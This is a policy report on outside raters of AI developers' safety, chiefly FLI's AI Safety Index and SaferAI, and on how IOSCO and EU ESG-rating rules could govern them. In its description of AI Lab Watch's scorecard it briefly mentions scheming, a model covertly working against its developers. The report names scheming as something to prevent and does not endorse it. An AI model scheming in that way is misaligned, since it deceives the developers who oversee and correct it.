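# Holding AI safety raters accountable for their own methods

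## Who rates AI developers' safety, and how a grade is made

An AI safety rating is a grade, score or rank that an outside organisation gives a company for how safely it builds and releases advanced AI, under a method the organisation has stated. These organisations (raters) range from an established nonprofit to one person with a website, and they choose which companies to grade. Companies normally neither request nor pay for their ratings, and a company that ignores a rater's questions still gets a grade.

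An auditor has access to a company's internal documents, records and staff, granted by contract or statute, and can check whether the company does what it has promised. A rater works from outside, mostly with what companies publish. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) explain that in their own ratings at the nonprofit SaferAI, a company with strong internal practices and thin documents can score below one with detailed documents and poor follow-through, and that outsiders cannot tell the two apart without an independent audit. Their example of poor follow-through is xAI, which released its model Grok 4 without a model card (the document in which a developer reports how it tested a model) after committing to share evaluation results.

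A model evaluation, by contrast, tests an AI system by giving it prompts or tasks and scoring its responses. The names can be confusing, because on 1 December 2026 the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis launched its own "Safety Index", which grades models, not companies. According to Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026), the index measures how reliably models refuse harmful requests while still answering harmless ones. It combines four public evaluations with one that the firm built to test whether refusals survive common adversarial techniques. A model could do very well on all five even if its developer had no whistleblowing policy and nobody with the authority to stop a release. Anthropic and OpenAI are expanding their work with outside evaluators, but Huo (2026), in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, reports doubts about both the state of the science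 and the evaluators' independence.

### The raters

The Future of Life Institute (FLI), a nonprofit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from technology, publishes the AI Safety Index. The first edition came out in November 2024 and covered six companies. The fourth, *AI Safety Index* (2026), came out in July 2026 and covers nine. FLI gathers the evidence, and a panel of outside experts sets the grades.

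SaferAI, based in France, grades only the safety frameworks in which developers set out how they will identify and contain catastrophic risks. Stelling and colleagues scored twelve of these frameworks against 65 weighted criteria, each on a scale from 0% to 100%. Anthropic scored highest at 34% and Cohere lowest at 8%, with a median of 18%. For each of the 780 pairs of company and criterion, they publish the score, the passages it is based on, their reasoning and a suggested improvement. SaferAI's early ratings were out of five, as its post *Towards Quantitative AI Risk Management* shows. SaferAI still updates its ratings, and FLI dates the latest update to July 2026, so some of the percentages above may have changed.

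AI Lab Watch is the work of one person, Zach Stein-Perlman. According to a notice on the site, he stopped maintaining it as of September 2025 and may return to it or hand it over. The scorecard gave seven companies a percentage in each of seven weighted categories. Risk assessment (27%) and the prevention of scheming (21%), which means a model covertly working against its developers, made up nearly half the weight. In an archived copy of AI Lab Watch (2025) with scores as of 13 July, Anthropic is first at 27% and DeepSeek last at 1%. Stein-Perlman expressed doubts about the scorecard's precision in *New scorecard evaluating AI companies on safety*, writing, "I don't feel great about the numbers". He mostly meant the scorecard as a collection of information.

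The Foundation Model Transparency Index comes from researchers at Stanford, MIT and Princeton. It began in October 2023, making it the oldest of the four, and its latest edition appeared in December 2025. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 indicators, which are the individual items on which a rater assesses a firm. The average was 40.69 out of 100, with IBM at 95 and xAI and Midjourney at 14. The index rates disclosure. Many indicators concern safety, such as whether a developer discloses its risk thresholds or whistleblower protections, but a firm earns the point for disclosing them even if they are poor. Companies have also become less willing to take part. According to the index's own site, Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), 30% of the companies contacted agreed to submit a report,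 down from 74% in 2024.

Other assessments appear occasionally alongside these four. For instance, eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* mentions an April 2026 risk-management assessment from UC Berkeley that covered several of the same developers.

The raters disagree about which companies do better. SaferAI scores Meta at 21% and Google DeepMind at 20%, while AI Lab Watch had Google DeepMind at 21% and Meta at 5%. FLI also places Google DeepMind well ahead. Stelling and colleagues attribute the difference to scope. SaferAI reads only the companies' frameworks, where Meta makes more explicit commitments on risk modelling and Google DeepMind relies on discretionary wording. The other two raters also count things like published safety research. That explanation seems right to readers who care about methodology, but it doesn't help anyone who sees only the ranking.

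### How FLI arrives at a grade

FLI's index is the best one to follow from start to finish, because it relies more on human judgement than the others do and describes its steps at some length.

Grading starts with 37 indicators in the Summer 2026 edition. Of these, 35 carry over from the Winter 2025 edition, and two, on safety incidents and military use, are new. FLI sorts the indicators into six domains, each of which receives its own grade.

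| Domain | Indicators | Examples of what reviewers look at |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Risk Assessment | 6 | tests for dangerous capabilities; outside testing before release |
| Current Harms | 9 | results on safety benchmarks; watermarking; incidents; military use |
| Safety Frameworks | 4 | how the published framework identifies, analyses, treats and governs risk |
| Existential Safety | 4 | strategy for controlling far more capable systems; safety research |
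| Governance & Accountability | 4 | legal structure; whistleblowing policy and track record |
| Information Sharing | 10 | published system prompts; voluntary commitments; positions on regulation |

To choose which companies to grade, FLI started from the models ranked highest on Arena, a public leaderboard, on 11 April 2026, and also considered whether a company was still investing at the frontier. It wanted at least one firm each from North America, Europe and Asia. DeepSeek had no model in the top ten at that point, but FLI kept it in for one more edition because of its sustained research.

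The evidence is mostly public: technical reports, policies, research papers, interviews, benchmark results and journalism. Some of it comes from other raters. SaferAI supplied the indicator set for the Safety Frameworks domain and shared its underlying evidence. For Existential Safety, FLI draws on AI Lab Watch's tracker of safety research, adding newer papers and companies missing from the tracker. FLI's own reviewers do the scoring in both cases, but a factual mistake in SaferAI's files could still end up in both SaferAI's ratings and FLI's, which look independent.

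To fill gaps, FLI e-mailed the companies a 35-question survey on 20 April. Nearly half of it was about whistleblowing, and the rest covered external testing, the internal use of models, and safety teams and practices. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Z.ai answered, but Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek, Mistral and xAI did not.

FLI stopped collecting evidence on 3 June 2026 and sent it to the reviewers the same day, in grading sheets that explain what each indicator covers, why it is included and what FLI found about each company. The sheets also summarise Chinese regulation, the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI and the relevant US state laws. FLI provides these summaries as context and tells reviewers not to use them as a marking scheme.

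Seven reviewers then graded the companies. Five are university researchers in machine learning or AI safety, including Stuart Russell of Berkeley and Yi Zeng of Renmin University. The other two are Robert Trager, who directs an AI governance programme at Oxford, and Sneha Revanur, who founded the youth advocacy group Encode. Each reviewer graded only the domains that matched their expertise. They gave each company one letter grade per domain on a scale of absolute standards, so in principle all nine companies could earn an A or an F. They did not score individual indicators, and FLI did not set weights within a domain, so a reviewer who thinks military use matters more than watermarking can grade that way.

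After that it is arithmetic. Each letter has a value on the US grade-point scale, from 4.3 for an A+ through 4.0 for an A and 3.7 for an A- down to 0 for an F. FLI averages the reviewers' grades in each domain, then averages the six domain scores:

domain score = sum of the reviewers' grades ÷ number of reviewers who graded that domain

overall score = sum of the six domain scores ÷ 6

The published letter grades are consistent with a cut-off rule in which a firm gets the highest letter whose value its score reaches. A score of 2.3 earns a C+, and a score of at least 2.0 but below 2.3 earns a C. FLI publishes the average scores and selected reviewer comments, but keeps the reviewers' individual grades confidential.

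The domains have equal weight but contain different numbers of indicators, so the indicators can differ in weight. If a reviewer weighed all the indicators within a domain equally, each of the four in Governance & Accountability would count for 1/24 of the overall score, and each of the ten in Information Sharing for 1/60. Reviewers don't have to do this, and outsiders cannot see which of them did.

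These were the overall results:

| Rated firm | Grade | Score | Answered the survey |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | C+ | 2.66 | yes |
| OpenAI | C | 2.28 | yes |
| Google DeepMind | C | 2.01 | yes |
| Meta | D+ | 1.32 | yes |
| Z.ai | D- | 0.88 | yes |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | 0.87 | no |
| xAI | F | 0.65 | no |
| DeepSeek | F | 0.47 | no |
| Mistral | F | 0.33 | no |

Existential Safety was the weakest domain. Nobody got more than a D+ there and six of the nine firms failed.

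The five firms that answered the survey are also the top five. Firms that take safety seriously may be more willing to answer, or their answers may give reviewers something to credit that they would not otherwise have seen. Answering also counts directly towards the grade, though it is only one of ten indicators under Information Sharing. Z.ai leads Alibaba Cloud by just 0.01, so the pattern does not deserve much weight. But Wan and colleagues found something similar in the transparency index, where companies that prepared their own reports scored considerably higher, and they concluded that a company's score depends heavily on the effort it puts in.

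### What the grades leave out

FLI is open about much of this. It relies mainly on public information, which companies control, so it struggles to tell poor transparency from poor practice. It cannot verify what companies report and has to assume that official statements are true, which it calls a significant limitation given the stakes. It also leaves out some practices because companies hardly ever disclose them, such as spending on the security of model weights, the files someone would need to steal to copy a model.

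FLI quotes one of its own reviewers, who found the Current Harms domain "not a fully representative assessment of current harm". Benchmarks and documented incidents miss many possible harms, such as effects on users' mental health or on education, and FLI advises readers to treat benchmark performance as a floor. It also concedes that the panel cannot cover every relevant field, that reviewers' backgrounds shape their judgements, and that letting experts choose how to weight the indicators makes grading somewhat less consistent.

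In its list of limitations, the Future of Life Institute (FLI) does not discuss how precise its letter grades are. In the Winter edition of its *AI Safety Index* (2025), OpenAI scored 2.31 and got a C+. Half a year later it scored 2.28 and got a C, 0.02 short of a C+. If three reviewers had graded a domain and one had given OpenAI a full letter more, the domain score would have risen by 0.33 and the overall score by about 0.06. If all seven reviewers had graded that domain, the same change by one reviewer would have raised the overall score by about 0.024, which is roughly enough. FLI marked OpenAI's drop to a C with a downward arrow in its results table, but the text beside the table still gives OpenAI a C+.

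### Who repeats them

Small errors and score changes of 0.03 matter because other publications repeat the grades, mostly without the caveats. Enterprise DNA, which writes for business leaders deciding which AI vendors to trust, recommends the index and reports that OpenAI "slipped from C+". A buyer who reads that will reasonably assume that something at OpenAI got worse. Something may have, but a drop of 0.03 is very weak evidence for it, because the two panels had slightly different members and used slightly different indicators.

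Press coverage simplifies the grades further. *It's 'kind of jarring'* (Kulp, 2025), a Fortune story on the Winter edition, reports in its headline that Meta, DeepSeek and xAI earned "some of the worst grades possible on an existential safety ...". All three did fail the Existential Safety domain, but it is one of six domains, and their overall grade was a D. Errors in coverage can also flatter a company. *The "Safest" AI Company Is Reportedly Linked to a Strike* (Krishan, 2026) calls Anthropic "the safest AI company in the world" because it ranked first among nine firms. Anthropic's grade was a C+, and the rater considers even the leaders far from adequate.

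Policymakers also drew on the 2023 edition of the transparency index, according to Wan and colleagues, for the EU AI Act's transparency requirements on general-purpose models and for the Foundation Model Transparency Act, a bill in the US Congress. This is the index team's own account of its influence, and it does not establish how much the index changed either text. The companies may be paying attention as well. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* quotes FLI's chair, Max Tegmark, as saying that the survey is "already having an impact in internal discussions", though he has an interest in believing so. If he is right, a badly chosen indicator misinforms readers and also draws a company's safety effort towards the wrong thing.

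Financial regulators have written rules for firms that grade companies' environmental, social and governance conduct for investors, and those rules suggest four duties for AI safety raters. A rater should publish its method in enough detail for an outsider to see how the evidence led to the grade. It should disclose conflicts of interest, which are ties or interests that could sway a reviewer's judgement or that a reasonable outsider would think could sway it. It should let rated companies check facts and reply before publication, and give them a way to get errors corrected afterwards. When the method changes, the rater should keep the earlier versions and record what changed, so that readers can tell whether a company's grade changed because of its conduct or because of the new method.

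## What IOSCO and the EU require of ESG raters, and whether this reaches AI safety ratings

By 2020 fund managers were using environmental, social and governance (ESG) ratings to choose investments and design products, but hardly any regulators supervised the firms that issued them. The International Organization of Securities Commissions (IOSCO), the global body of securities regulators, held roundtables on the market in December 2020 and sent a questionnaire to more than 65 raters, users of ratings and rated companies in January 2021.

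Most of the problems described in IOSCO's *Environmental, Social and Governance (ESG) Ratings and Data Products Providers* (2021) could also arise with AI safety ratings. Raters did not agree on what they were measuring, and very few respondents had a working definition of an ESG risk. Methods were so opaque that both a user and a rated company called them a "black box". Companies complained that some raters changed their methods fairly often without telling anyone, which made it hard to follow a company's performance over time. Some raters sold consulting to the companies they graded, including advice on how to get a better rating.

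Communication with rated companies was poor at every stage. Questionnaires arrived at unpredictable times, and companies often could not tell how raters would use the answers. Some companies believed that raters had given them failing marks for not supplying data, without warning them that a missing answer could count against them. (The developers at the bottom of FLI's table ignored its survey and could make the same complaint.) Investors usually received the final report before the company did, and some raters charged the company for a copy.

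IOSCO's evidence comes from a fairly small group that chose to respond, including 19 organisations that use ratings. It is good evidence that these things happened, though weak evidence of how often. IOSCO also heard little about what raters were doing well to avoid conflicts of interest, so its advice on that point is based less on existing practice.

### Ten recommendations that bind nobody

IOSCO responded with ten recommendations. They cover everyone involved in a rating, including the companies on the receiving end.

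| Recommendation | Addressed to | Subject |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Regulators | paying more attention to ESG ratings and the firms that issue them |
| 2–6 | Raters | written procedures and defined methods; independence; conflicts of interest; public disclosure; confidential information |
| 7 | Investors and other users | finding out what a rating measures, and how, before relying on it |
| 8–9 | Raters, in their dealings with rated companies | collecting information efficiently; dealing with problems that companies point out |
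| 10 | Rated companies | making their disclosures easier to find |

IOSCO's recommendations are not binding, and a rater would break no rule by ignoring them. Each contains the words "could consider", including the one about regulators focusing more attention on the market. IOSCO lists concrete steps for most of them, such as publishing the relative weight of each criterion or giving a company time to point out factual errors, but it describes these steps as voluntary illustrations.

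Nobody can force AI safety raters to follow rules written for ESG raters, but IOSCO's recommendations are voluntary, so an AI safety rater can adopt them whether or not its grades count as ESG ratings. Most AI safety grades probably would not count, because IOSCO defines an ESG rating partly by how the rater markets it. The recommendations have no size threshold and no exemption for non-profits, and the estimate of 160 providers worldwide that IOSCO quotes includes non-profits.

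IOSCO advises regulators against using ESG ratings as a basis for compliance in legal or supervisory frameworks, because it wants to avoid mechanical reliance on them. This advice is also relevant to anyone who wants to write AI safety grades into law. A procurement rule that required a C+ or better from a particular AI safety rater would create the same kind of reliance, on a grade that can change when the score moves by 0.03.

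### How the EU turned the advice into a system

Three years later the EU made many of these suggestions compulsory through *Regulation (EU) 2024/3005* (2024), or the EU ESG Ratings Regulation. It dates from November 2024 and has applied since 2 July 2026. Legislators cited IOSCO's report in the recitals, the introductory paragraphs that explain a law's aims but do not create duties. They also worried that member states, none of which supervised ESG raters, would each write their own rules. Under a separate UK regime, ESG raters will need authorisation from 29 June 2028, according to Professional Adviser's *FCA brings ESG ratings providers under scope for first time* (2026).

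An ESG rater established in the EU applies for permission to operate to the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), which also supervises the raters it authorises. ESMA has 25 working days to check that the application is complete, then 90 working days to decide, or 120 in more complicated cases. If ESMA misses the deadline for its decision, the application counts as rejected. Investors can check whether a rater is authorised in ESMA's public register.

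Article 16 bars an authorised rater from consulting for investors or companies, issuing credit ratings and auditing financial statements. The rater may offer banking, insurance or investment services if it keeps them separate from its rating work, and it may run financial benchmarks, such as stock indices, if ESMA accepts its safeguards. The ban applies to the legal entity, so a corporate group can still offer both ratings and the banned services through separate companies. An equivalent rule for AI safety would stop a rater from selling developers advice on their safety frameworks while grading those frameworks.

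Article 23 of the EU Regulation requires an ESG rater to publish 17 kinds of information on its website, including an overview of its method and data sources, the limits of both, and the main risks of conflicts of interest. Article 24 requires it to give more detail to paying users and rated companies. A rater that lets a user disclose a rating must also make sure that a link to the public information accompanies the rating. Such a link would have helped readers of the articles that repeated FLI's grades without the caveats, but the Regulation defines "users" as those who receive ratings under a subscription or other contract, which excludes a journalist who reads a free website.

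Other articles cover records, complaints, staff who own shares in rated companies, and notice to a company before its first rating.

### The rule against interfering with grades

Article 28 bars ESMA, the European Commission and national authorities from interfering with the content of ESG ratings or methods. ESMA can penalise a rater for hiding its weights, but it cannot tell the rater to change them. The legislators wanted raters to keep using different methods, partly to meet users' different needs and partly to encourage competition.

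The case for such a rule is even stronger in AI safety, because governments buy AI systems, try to attract the companies that build them and argue with those companies over legislation. FLI's Information Sharing domain includes companies' positions on regulation. A government with influence over the method could reward developers for supporting its bills, and readers would struggle to notice.

A rater can fully disclose a bad method. Article 15(7) does require methods to be "rigorous, systematic, independent and capable of justification", but the European Union left open how ESMA can enforce "rigorous" without judging the method itself. ESMA can check whether a rating followed the rater's published method without judging whether that method is good. It is unclear what else ESMA can check without making that judgment.

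The legislators seem to have had doubts too. The Commission must evaluate the Regulation by 2 January 2029, including whether the law and its rule against interference have improved the quality of ratings. Until then, the argument that transparency without control of content leads to better ratings is plausible but mostly untested.

### What small raters can skip

Most AI safety raters are tiny by the standards of financial services, so the full regime is less relevant to them than Article 5, which creates a temporary regime for small raters established in the EU. To qualify, a rater must stay within at least two of three limits, which ESMA's *ESG Rating Providers* gives as a balance sheet total of €5 million, turnover of €10 million and an average of 50 employees. A rater that belongs to a group must also meet the limits at group level.

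A small rater notifies ESMA and waits for registration, without having to apply for authorisation. It then has to comply with only a handful of provisions:

- Article 15(1): independence from political and economic influence.
- Article 15(5): internal policies that keep business interests from affecting ratings.
- Article 15(7): rigorous methods, applied consistently and transparently.
- Articles 23 and 24: both layers of disclosure.
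- Articles 32 to 37: ESMA's powers to request information, investigate, inspect and penalise.

Set against the four duties proposed for AI safety raters, the difference between the two regimes looks like this:

| Duty | Full regime | Small-rater regime |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Publish the method | both layers of disclosure | the same |
| Disclose conflicts of interest | disclosure, a ban on consulting and detailed rules for staff | disclosure, independence and internal policies; no ban on consulting |
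| Let companies check facts and obtain corrections | notice before the first rating; a complaints procedure | neither, though the rater must disclose how it deals with data problems |
| Keep track of method changes | disclosure of changes; a yearly review of the method | disclosure of changes |

The disclosure duties therefore remain almost unchanged, while most of the duties that require procedures and staff no longer apply. This is generally a sensible way to reduce the burden. A small rater has to know its own method to use it, so writing the method down takes relatively little work, while a separate complaints function could occupy a large part of a five-person team.

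The EU exempts small raters from having to tell companies that a grade is coming, and AI safety raters should not copy this exemption. The work involved depends mainly on how many companies a rater covers, not on the rater's size. Giving notice is a real burden for a firm that rates thousands of companies, but FLI rates nine and SaferAI has rated twelve, so either could do it with a dozen e-mails.

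The lighter regime is also temporary, and the European Union presented it as help for small firms entering the market. A rater leaves it when it grows too large or three years after registration, whichever comes first, and then has six months to apply for full authorisation. It can still ask ESMA to waive the requirements for internal controls, a yearly review of the method and a permanent oversight function.

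### The first five months

Raters already operating in the EU when the Regulation entered into force, at the start of January 2025, got a transition period. According to ESMA's *Public Statement on Publication or distribution of ESG ratings by third parties* (2026), medium and large raters had to notify ESMA by 2 August 2026 and apply for authorisation or recognition by 2 November. Small raters had until 2 November to notify. Third parties could keep distributing these raters' grades while ESMA considered the applications. A rater that misses its final deadline has to stop operating in the EU.

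Even ESMA's own guidance was inconsistent about the deadline for small raters. The timetable on its web page gives them until 2 August, three months earlier than the Regulation does. ESMA's published answer on the transition gives the correct date of 2 November and says that small raters should ideally notify ESMA by 2 September. A small rater that read only the web page in September could have concluded that it was too late.

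The detailed rules also arrived late. ESMA's *Final Report on Technical Standards under ESG Rating Regulation* (2025), which contains drafts on disclosure and other subjects, came out on 15 October 2025. According to *Regulation on ESG rating providers*, by the law firm Arendt, the Commission adopted the standard on the contents of applications on 26 May 2026, five weeks before the Regulation began to apply, and the standard still needed approval from Parliament and the Council. Linklaters, another law firm, reports that one of the delegated regulations was published on 28 July 2026 and applies retroactively from 2 July, so raters were subject to it for almost four weeks before they could read the published text.

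ESMA's *List of registered ESG providers in accordance with the Regulation (EU) 2024/3005* (2026) contained 13 names on 13 August 2026, all small firms registered under the light regime in Article 5. Five are German, four Italian, two Austrian, one French and one Slovak. ESMA had registered them within six weeks of the start date, so the light regime can work quickly. The list does not show how large raters will fare. If a large rater applied on 2 November, ESMA could take until April or May 2027 to decide, and small raters that waited for the deadline may not hear until March.

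### Does an AI safety grade count as an ESG rating?

These rules apply to an AI safety rater only if its grade meets the definition in Article 3 and no exclusion in Article 2(2) applies. ESMA's *Self-Assessment Tool* (2026) for products uses the same two-step test.

Under Article 3(1), an ESG rating is an opinion or score about a company's environmental, social and human rights, or governance characteristics, or about its exposure to risks or its impact in those areas. It must use an established method and a defined ranking system. A product can meet this definition whatever the rater calls it, including an "AI safety index". Article 3(7) expressly includes ratings of companies that did not ask to be rated and did not supply any information.

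The requirement for a ranking system is the easiest one for AI safety ratings to meet. ESMA (2026) explained on 22 May that such a system needs at least two predetermined, ordered categories, with a minimum and a maximum, and can use letters, numbers or colours. FLI's scale from F to A+ fits this description, and SaferAI's percentages probably do too.

It is less clear whether FLI's method qualifies. Article 3(2) requires an ESG rating that relies on an analyst's judgement to follow a "rule-based methodology". A lawyer could argue that FLI has no rule for the central step, in which reviewers weigh the indicators within a domain. If that argument succeeded, it would have the perverse effect of letting a rater avoid the disclosure duties by leaving more to its reviewers' discretion.

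The hardest question is whether AI safety is an environmental, social or governance matter. Article 3 of the EU Regulation defines thirteen terms, but it doesn't define these factors. FLI's domain on governance and accountability surely qualifies, and current harms to users look like a social or human rights matter. Existential safety is harder to place. A disaster caused by an AI system would certainly have a social impact, but the Regulation is meant to support sustainable finance, and nothing in it suggests that the legislators were thinking of companies losing control of their own models.

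On balance, the wording favours a broad reading. Recital 26 extends the rules to ratings of a single factor or part of one, and recital 42 refers to the use of ESG ratings in procurement and supply chains as well as in finance. An overall grade that includes a governance domain probably meets the definition, but a separate grade for existential safety might not. A rater unsure whether the rules apply should e-mail ESMA, which takes questions about scope.

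Grades for AI models, like those in Artificial Analysis' Safety Index, probably fall outside the EU rules. Article 3(7) limits rated items to legal persons, public bodies and financial instruments or products, and a language model is none of these. However, the developer is a legal person, and the definition includes anything "implicitly rated", so the rules could arguably cover a model grade that readers take as a judgment of the developer.

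### Applying the test to different raters

Even if an AI safety grade counts as an ESG rating, the Regulation covers it only if the rater is a legal person that issues ratings "on a professional basis" and operates in the EU. According to ESMA's *Self-Assessment Tool* (2026) for organisations, a professional basis means issuing ratings as a professional or commercial service, so the rater need not make money. If Zach Stein-Perlman ran AI Lab Watch in his own name, the Regulation does not cover it, because he is a natural person. Recital 24 also excludes individuals who publish ratings for non-commercial purposes.

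Article 2(1) determines whether the EU rules cover a US non-profit that publishes its grades free on its website. A rater established outside the EU counts as operating there only when it distributes ratings by subscription or another contract to certain recipients, such as EU financial firms, companies covered by EU accounting law and public authorities. Publishing on a free website involves no such contract, so FLI's index falls outside the rules if FLI has no establishment in the EU that the law would recognise. Under recital 28, an establishment can be any real activity carried on through stable arrangements, so a permanent European office working on the index could bring it under the rules.

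A non-profit established in the EU counts as operating there if it publishes its ratings on a website. A free PDF published from Paris can therefore fall within the law's territorial scope even if the same PDF published from California would not. Article 2(2)(q) exempts the Paris rater, however, because it excludes ratings that non-profits publish for non-commercial purposes. SaferAI, a non-profit based in France, should qualify for this exemption if its legal form matches that description and it gives its ratings away.

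A non-profit loses the exemption if it charges companies to report data or get rated through its platform, or charges users for access to any information on the ratings. Even a non-profit that published its grades for free would have to comply with the Regulation if it sold the underlying spreadsheet to investors. If it was small, it could use the lighter regime, but it would still need to register with ESMA.

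Some worrying arrangements do not clearly trigger the exception. A non-profit could accept a donation from a company it grades, since a donation is not a charge for being rated. It could also advise a developer for a fee while publishing that developer's grade for free. ESMA might decide that such a rater no longer has a non-commercial purpose, but the exception does not mention consulting, even though consulting was one of the problems that prompted IOSCO to act.

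A firm that sells AI safety scores to investors gets no such exemption. If it is established in the EU, it needs authorisation, or registration if it is small. A firm established elsewhere that sells to EU financial firms can qualify in three ways. The Commission can declare its home country's rules equivalent, an authorised EU company in the same group can endorse its ratings, or ESMA can recognise it if its turnover is low enough. Recognition requires a legal representative in the EU and compliance with the full Regulation, so a small American firm would face duties that a small French competitor can avoid for three years.

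The seller could still stay outside the regulation by selling data that does not amount to a rating, which Article 2(2)(e) excludes. A table showing which developers have a whistleblowing policy, without points or grades, would probably qualify, even though investors could use it to build a ranking. An EU investor may also, on its own initiative, buy a rating from a foreign rater if no authorised rater offers a substitute, but the rater cannot make such sales regularly.

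| Rater, assuming its grade is an ESG rating | Operating in the EU? | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| US non-profit with a free website | no | outside |
| EU non-profit with a free website | yes | exempt under Article 2(2)(q) |
| EU non-profit that charges for rating data | yes | inside; light regime if small |
| Individual with a free website | not a legal person | outside |
| EU firm selling scores to investors | yes | inside; light regime if small |
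| US firm selling scores to EU investors | yes | inside; no light regime |

So none of the raters described so far is likely to have a legal duty under the Regulation, as long as they keep giving their grades away. Recital 23 nevertheless states that exempt non-profits should try to meet the transparency requirements where these apply to them. This creates no obligation, but it shows which part of the Regulation the legislators thought a non-profit could manage. The chapter called "Transparency requirements" consists of Articles 23 and 24, which are also central to the regime for small commercial raters. A few of the required items, such as whether the rating considers the Paris Agreement on climate change, make no sense for AI safety, but most of the others would transfer with little change.

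### Where the comparison with ESG ratings breaks down

Investors usually pay for ESG ratings by subscription, which gives them an interest in quality and the option of cancelling. Readers of FLI's and SaferAI's AI safety grades pay nothing, so they have no subscription to cancel, and a careless rater can keep its funding as long as its donors are happy. The EU's disclosure list for ESG raters was designed for companies with owners and customers. It includes the rater's ownership structure and the basis for its fees but has no separate item for donors, so a non-profit could complete both items truthfully without disclosing who funds its ratings.

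The people who rely on AI safety grades also differ from those who rely on ESG ratings. IOSCO found that professional investors generally did not formally verify ESG ratings, though some examined the rater before signing a contract, and almost all the large asset managers were using or building ratings of their own. If well-staffed funds with money at stake do little checking, a reader who sees an AI safety grade in a news story will probably do none. The EU's more detailed layer of disclosure goes only to rated companies and people with a contract, so that reader would not see it. A free AI safety rater should publish both layers, because copying the EU's arrangement literally would give the companies it grades a fuller explanation than everybody else.

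There are also far fewer AI safety raters than ESG raters. IOSCO cites an estimate by the consultancy KPMG of 160 ESG raters and data providers. A few global firms dominated that market at the time, but an investor who distrusts one rating can usually buy another. AI safety has at most four regular raters, one of which has stopped updating, and two of the others share evidence. Each rater's mistakes are therefore more damaging, because fewer independent grades exist to contradict them. Heavy regulation is also riskier. If compliance drove ten ESG raters out of business, investors would still have many to choose from, but losing two AI safety raters could leave readers with a single opinion.

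Measurement in AI safety is also less mature than in ESG, although IOSCO's respondents could not agree on ESG definitions either. ESG raters told IOSCO that they check a company's figures against previous years, its competitors and sources such as government databases, and EU law now requires many large companies to publish sustainability statements. FLI has nine companies to compare and has to take their official statements as true. There is no agreed unit for measuring how well a developer could control a system far more capable than today's. The EU's list includes an explanation of whether and how a method is based on scientific evidence, and an honest AI safety rater will often have to say that its method relies on the judgement of a few experts.

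## Publishing a method that outsiders can check

A rater that relies on expert judgement can publish what the experts saw, the grades they gave and the steps from those grades to the final score, even though it cannot reduce the judgement itself to a formula. IOSCO's fifth recommendation lists what an ESG rater might publish, and Annex III of the European Union's ESG Ratings Regulation has a similar list. Together, the two lists cover most of what a reader of an AI safety rating needs.

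### What to publish

| Item | IOSCO | EU, free to everyone | In an AI safety rating |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Objective | yes | yes | whether the grade measures risk, effort or disclosure |
| What the rating covers | business activities and group entities | factors and topics | which parts of a company count |
| Criteria | each criterion and its indicators | topics only | each indicator and what satisfies it |
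| Weights | of each criterion | of the three main categories | of domains, and of indicators within them |
| Sources | principal sources | overview, and whether they are public | the same, with a cut-off date |
| Missing information | how the rater treats it | how the rater estimates it | what a company gets for silence |
| Time horizon | yes | yes | past conduct, or plans for future models |
| Meaning of a grade | each category | whether absolute or relative | what separates a C from a C+ |
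| Limitations | not listed | yes | the same |
| Use of AI in rating | not listed | yes, with its limitations and risks | the same |

The EU's public list is weaker than IOSCO's on weights. It includes weights only for the environmental, social and governance categories, and only rated companies and paying users get the indicators and the weighting method. Article 23 of the Regulation does, however, require an ESG rater to give separate environmental, social and governance ratings unless it discloses the weights it used to combine them. An AI safety rater could follow the same rule and publish an overall grade only if it also publishes the weights behind it.

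Both models allow raters to keep business secrets. IOSCO wants raters to balance openness against protecting proprietary information, and Article 15(13) of the EU Regulation exempts trade secrets from disclosure. A non-profit that publishes its grades for free loses no sales when somebody copies its rubric, so it has little reason to use either exception.

Some of these items matter more than they seem to, such as what a rating covers. SaferAI and the Future of Life Institute (FLI) grade Google DeepMind, while the Foundation Model Transparency Index grades Google. Yet FLI reports that its reviewers criticised Google DeepMind for how Google behaves on policy, and for lawsuits over the chatbots of a separate company, Character.ai. That may be fair, but readers should know whether a rater holds a subsidiary responsible for the conduct of its parent and its parent's business partners.

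How raters score missing information matters even more, because the weaker companies publish so little. SaferAI gives a criterion 0% if the company's framework does not mention it, and the transparency index gives no point without disclosure. FLI lets its reviewers decide, and they disagreed. When they graded governance at DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral, some found little to evaluate, while others noted that nobody had reported retaliation against whistleblowers there. A reviewer who treats silence as failure and one who treats it as a clean record could give very different grades on the same evidence. FLI deserves credit for reporting the disagreement, but it does not show how much it affected the grades.

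Raters also need to state what their grades mean. Stelling and colleagues define seven levels for SaferAI's criteria, from 0% (no mention) through 25% (partially addressed, with sparse details) and 50% (moderately addressed, with important gaps) to 100%. They deliberately chose an aspirational benchmark, derived from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. A company that adopted the best practice of any competitor on every criterion would still score only 51%. Anthropic's 34% looks like a dismal fail until the reader knows that it is about two-thirds of that 51%. FLI's reviewers used SaferAI's indicators on a later version of Anthropic's framework and gave it a B-, which could easily reflect the same opinion as the 34%, even though the two grades seem to conflict.

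The transparency index sets a decent example of disclosing AI use. Wan and colleagues explain that they used AI agents to search for information about companies, but that the agents could not replace the team's own search and the team checked every item they retrieved. A rater should also mention that checking what an agent found does not reveal what it missed. FLI doesn't mention AI tools in its account of how it gathered evidence. At least two links in its report carry a tag that ChatGPT adds to the links it provides, so somebody probably found those sources with it. Using AI this way is now ordinary research practice, and FLI could have disclosed it in one sentence.

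### Understanding, recalculating and regrading

An outsider can do three things with a published method. Understanding it means knowing what the rater looked at and how it arrived at a grade. Recalculating means reproducing the published score from the published components. Regrading means scoring the evidence independently and finding where the results differ from the rater's.

SaferAI supports all three. Averaging the four dimension scores that Stelling and colleagues publish for each company reproduces all twelve overall scores. Readers can check the lower-level scores in the same way. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Identification* (2025), an evidence sheet for an earlier edition of the index, includes an older set of SaferAI's scores with their weights. In that set, Anthropic scored 50% for covering the risks in the literature and 10% for justifying the risks it left out.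 The two criteria have equal weight, so the combined score is 30%. That score makes up 40% of the risk identification score, which makes up 25% of the overall score.

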